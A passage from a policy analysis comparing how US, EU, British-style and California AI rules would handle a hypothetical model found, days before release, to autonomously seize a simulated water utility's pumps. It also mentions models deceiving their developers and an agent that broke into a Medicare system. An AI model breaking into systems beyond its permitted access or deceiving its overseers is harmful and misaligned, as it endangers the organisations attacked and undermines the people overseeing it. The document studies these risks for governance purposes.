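| White House accord | Each company, within a short list of dangers | Each company | Internal team and an auditor the company hires | Nobody, short of new law | Everywhere |
| Safety-case law, as in British offshore oil | Legislature and courts | The operator | Public regulator | The regulator, by rejecting the case | In the operator's written argument |
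| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Congress in outline; verifiers decide what is adequate | The developer, above a federal minimum | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | Under Secretary, for verifiers' licences; Commerce Secretary, for dangerous models | In the developer's framework, and in what it must show the verifier |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU legislators in outline; developers set detailed criteria | The developer, guided by a code | The Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission, by restricting or recalling a model | In consultation on the code, and in reports to the AI Office |
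| California's SB 53 | Mostly the developer | The developer | The state, from reports; Illinois adds auditors | No official can stop a model; a court can fine the company | In the published safety plan |

### A week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on 8 March. On 1 March its testers find that the model can break into a simulated water company and take control of the pumps without human help. The developer hadn't expected this and had planned safeguards for a weaker model.

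Under the accord, the company's internal team would probably learn of the discovery at once, because it runs the controls. The board committee receives the team's reports, and the auditor might hear of the discovery if its contract allows. The accord doesn't require the company to tell anyone else. The company could choose to tell the government, since Trump set up a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

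The company's executives decide what to do, under whatever oversight the board committee chooses to give. If they release the model and somebody uses it to attack a real water company, the accord provides for no penalty. Victims could try to sue, and the FTC might act if the company had broken a specific promise.

Under a principle-based law that only states a duty to keep risk acceptably low, the developer again decides for itself whether its safeguards are enough. It has more reason to be careful than under the accord, because a regulator can later ask it to justify that decision, and a bad answer would be an offence. It should write down its reasons before 8 March.

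In the stricter form that Britain uses for oil platforms, the discovery would change the case the regulator had accepted. The developer would have to revise its argument and resubmit it before release. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the model stays unreleased if nobody acts. It would also cause the most needless delay if the danger turned out to be slight, since a slow regulator could hold up a useful model for months.

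The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The bill's definition covers stolen models, actual harm, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers outside a test, so it excludes a dangerous ability that appears in a controlled test. The developer must give its licensed verifier whatever the verifier asks for, but the verification section doesn't clearly require the developer to disclose bad news unasked between reports.

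Suppose that the verifier hears anyway, and concludes on 3 March that its last favourable report no longer holds. It has seven days to send a supplementary report to the developer and the government. If it does so on 10 March, the developer has until 17 March to say what it will do about the problem, and the verifier has until 24 March to give an opinion on that answer. The developer's formal response reaches the Under Secretary by 31 March, more than three weeks after the release date, and none of these steps stops the release.

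The emergency route is faster. If the verifier judges that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, which would be 6 March. He could provisionally suspend the release the next day. This route depends on whether an ability seen in a test counts as "imminent" when the release is five days away. A verifier with only one other customer may be inclined to decide that it doesn't, because it could lose the developer's business.

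If the developer releases the model and turns out to be wrong, it could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, though mainly for breaking its own framework or the bill's procedures. The bill doesn't directly penalise a developer for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is required. The verifier could lose its licence unless it had given the right warning. The water company could still sue the developer under ordinary law, because the bill's immunity covers only the verifier.

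**Public law.** In Europe, a company that signed the code must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time it releases the model there, though it may get a short extension in some cases. The report would have to deal with the attack on the water company. Under the code, the developer must not go ahead if the model fails a test of acceptable risk that the developer itself sets and applies. The Commission has no power to approve models before release. It could demand documents and test the model within the week if it moved very quickly, but it would more probably act after the release.

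California's law wouldn't require the company to tell the state anything before 8 March. The company would have to publish a summary of its assessment with the release, and it regularly sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

The European Commission could fine a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for breaking its duties, while California's maximum is $1 million for each violation. The Commission could also have the model withdrawn. That works if the model runs on the company's own computers, but it achieves very little if the company has let people download the weights.

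California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The federal FRONTIER Act would cut the 15 days to 72 hours. After its security team recorded the Medicare breach, OpenAI took about a month to tell Services Australia. Under the bill, the report would have gone to the Under Secretary, if the breach counted as a loss of control. Neither the bill's reporting rules nor its sponsors' summary includes a duty to tell the organisation that the agent broke into, even though that organisation is the one that needs to change its passwords in this example.
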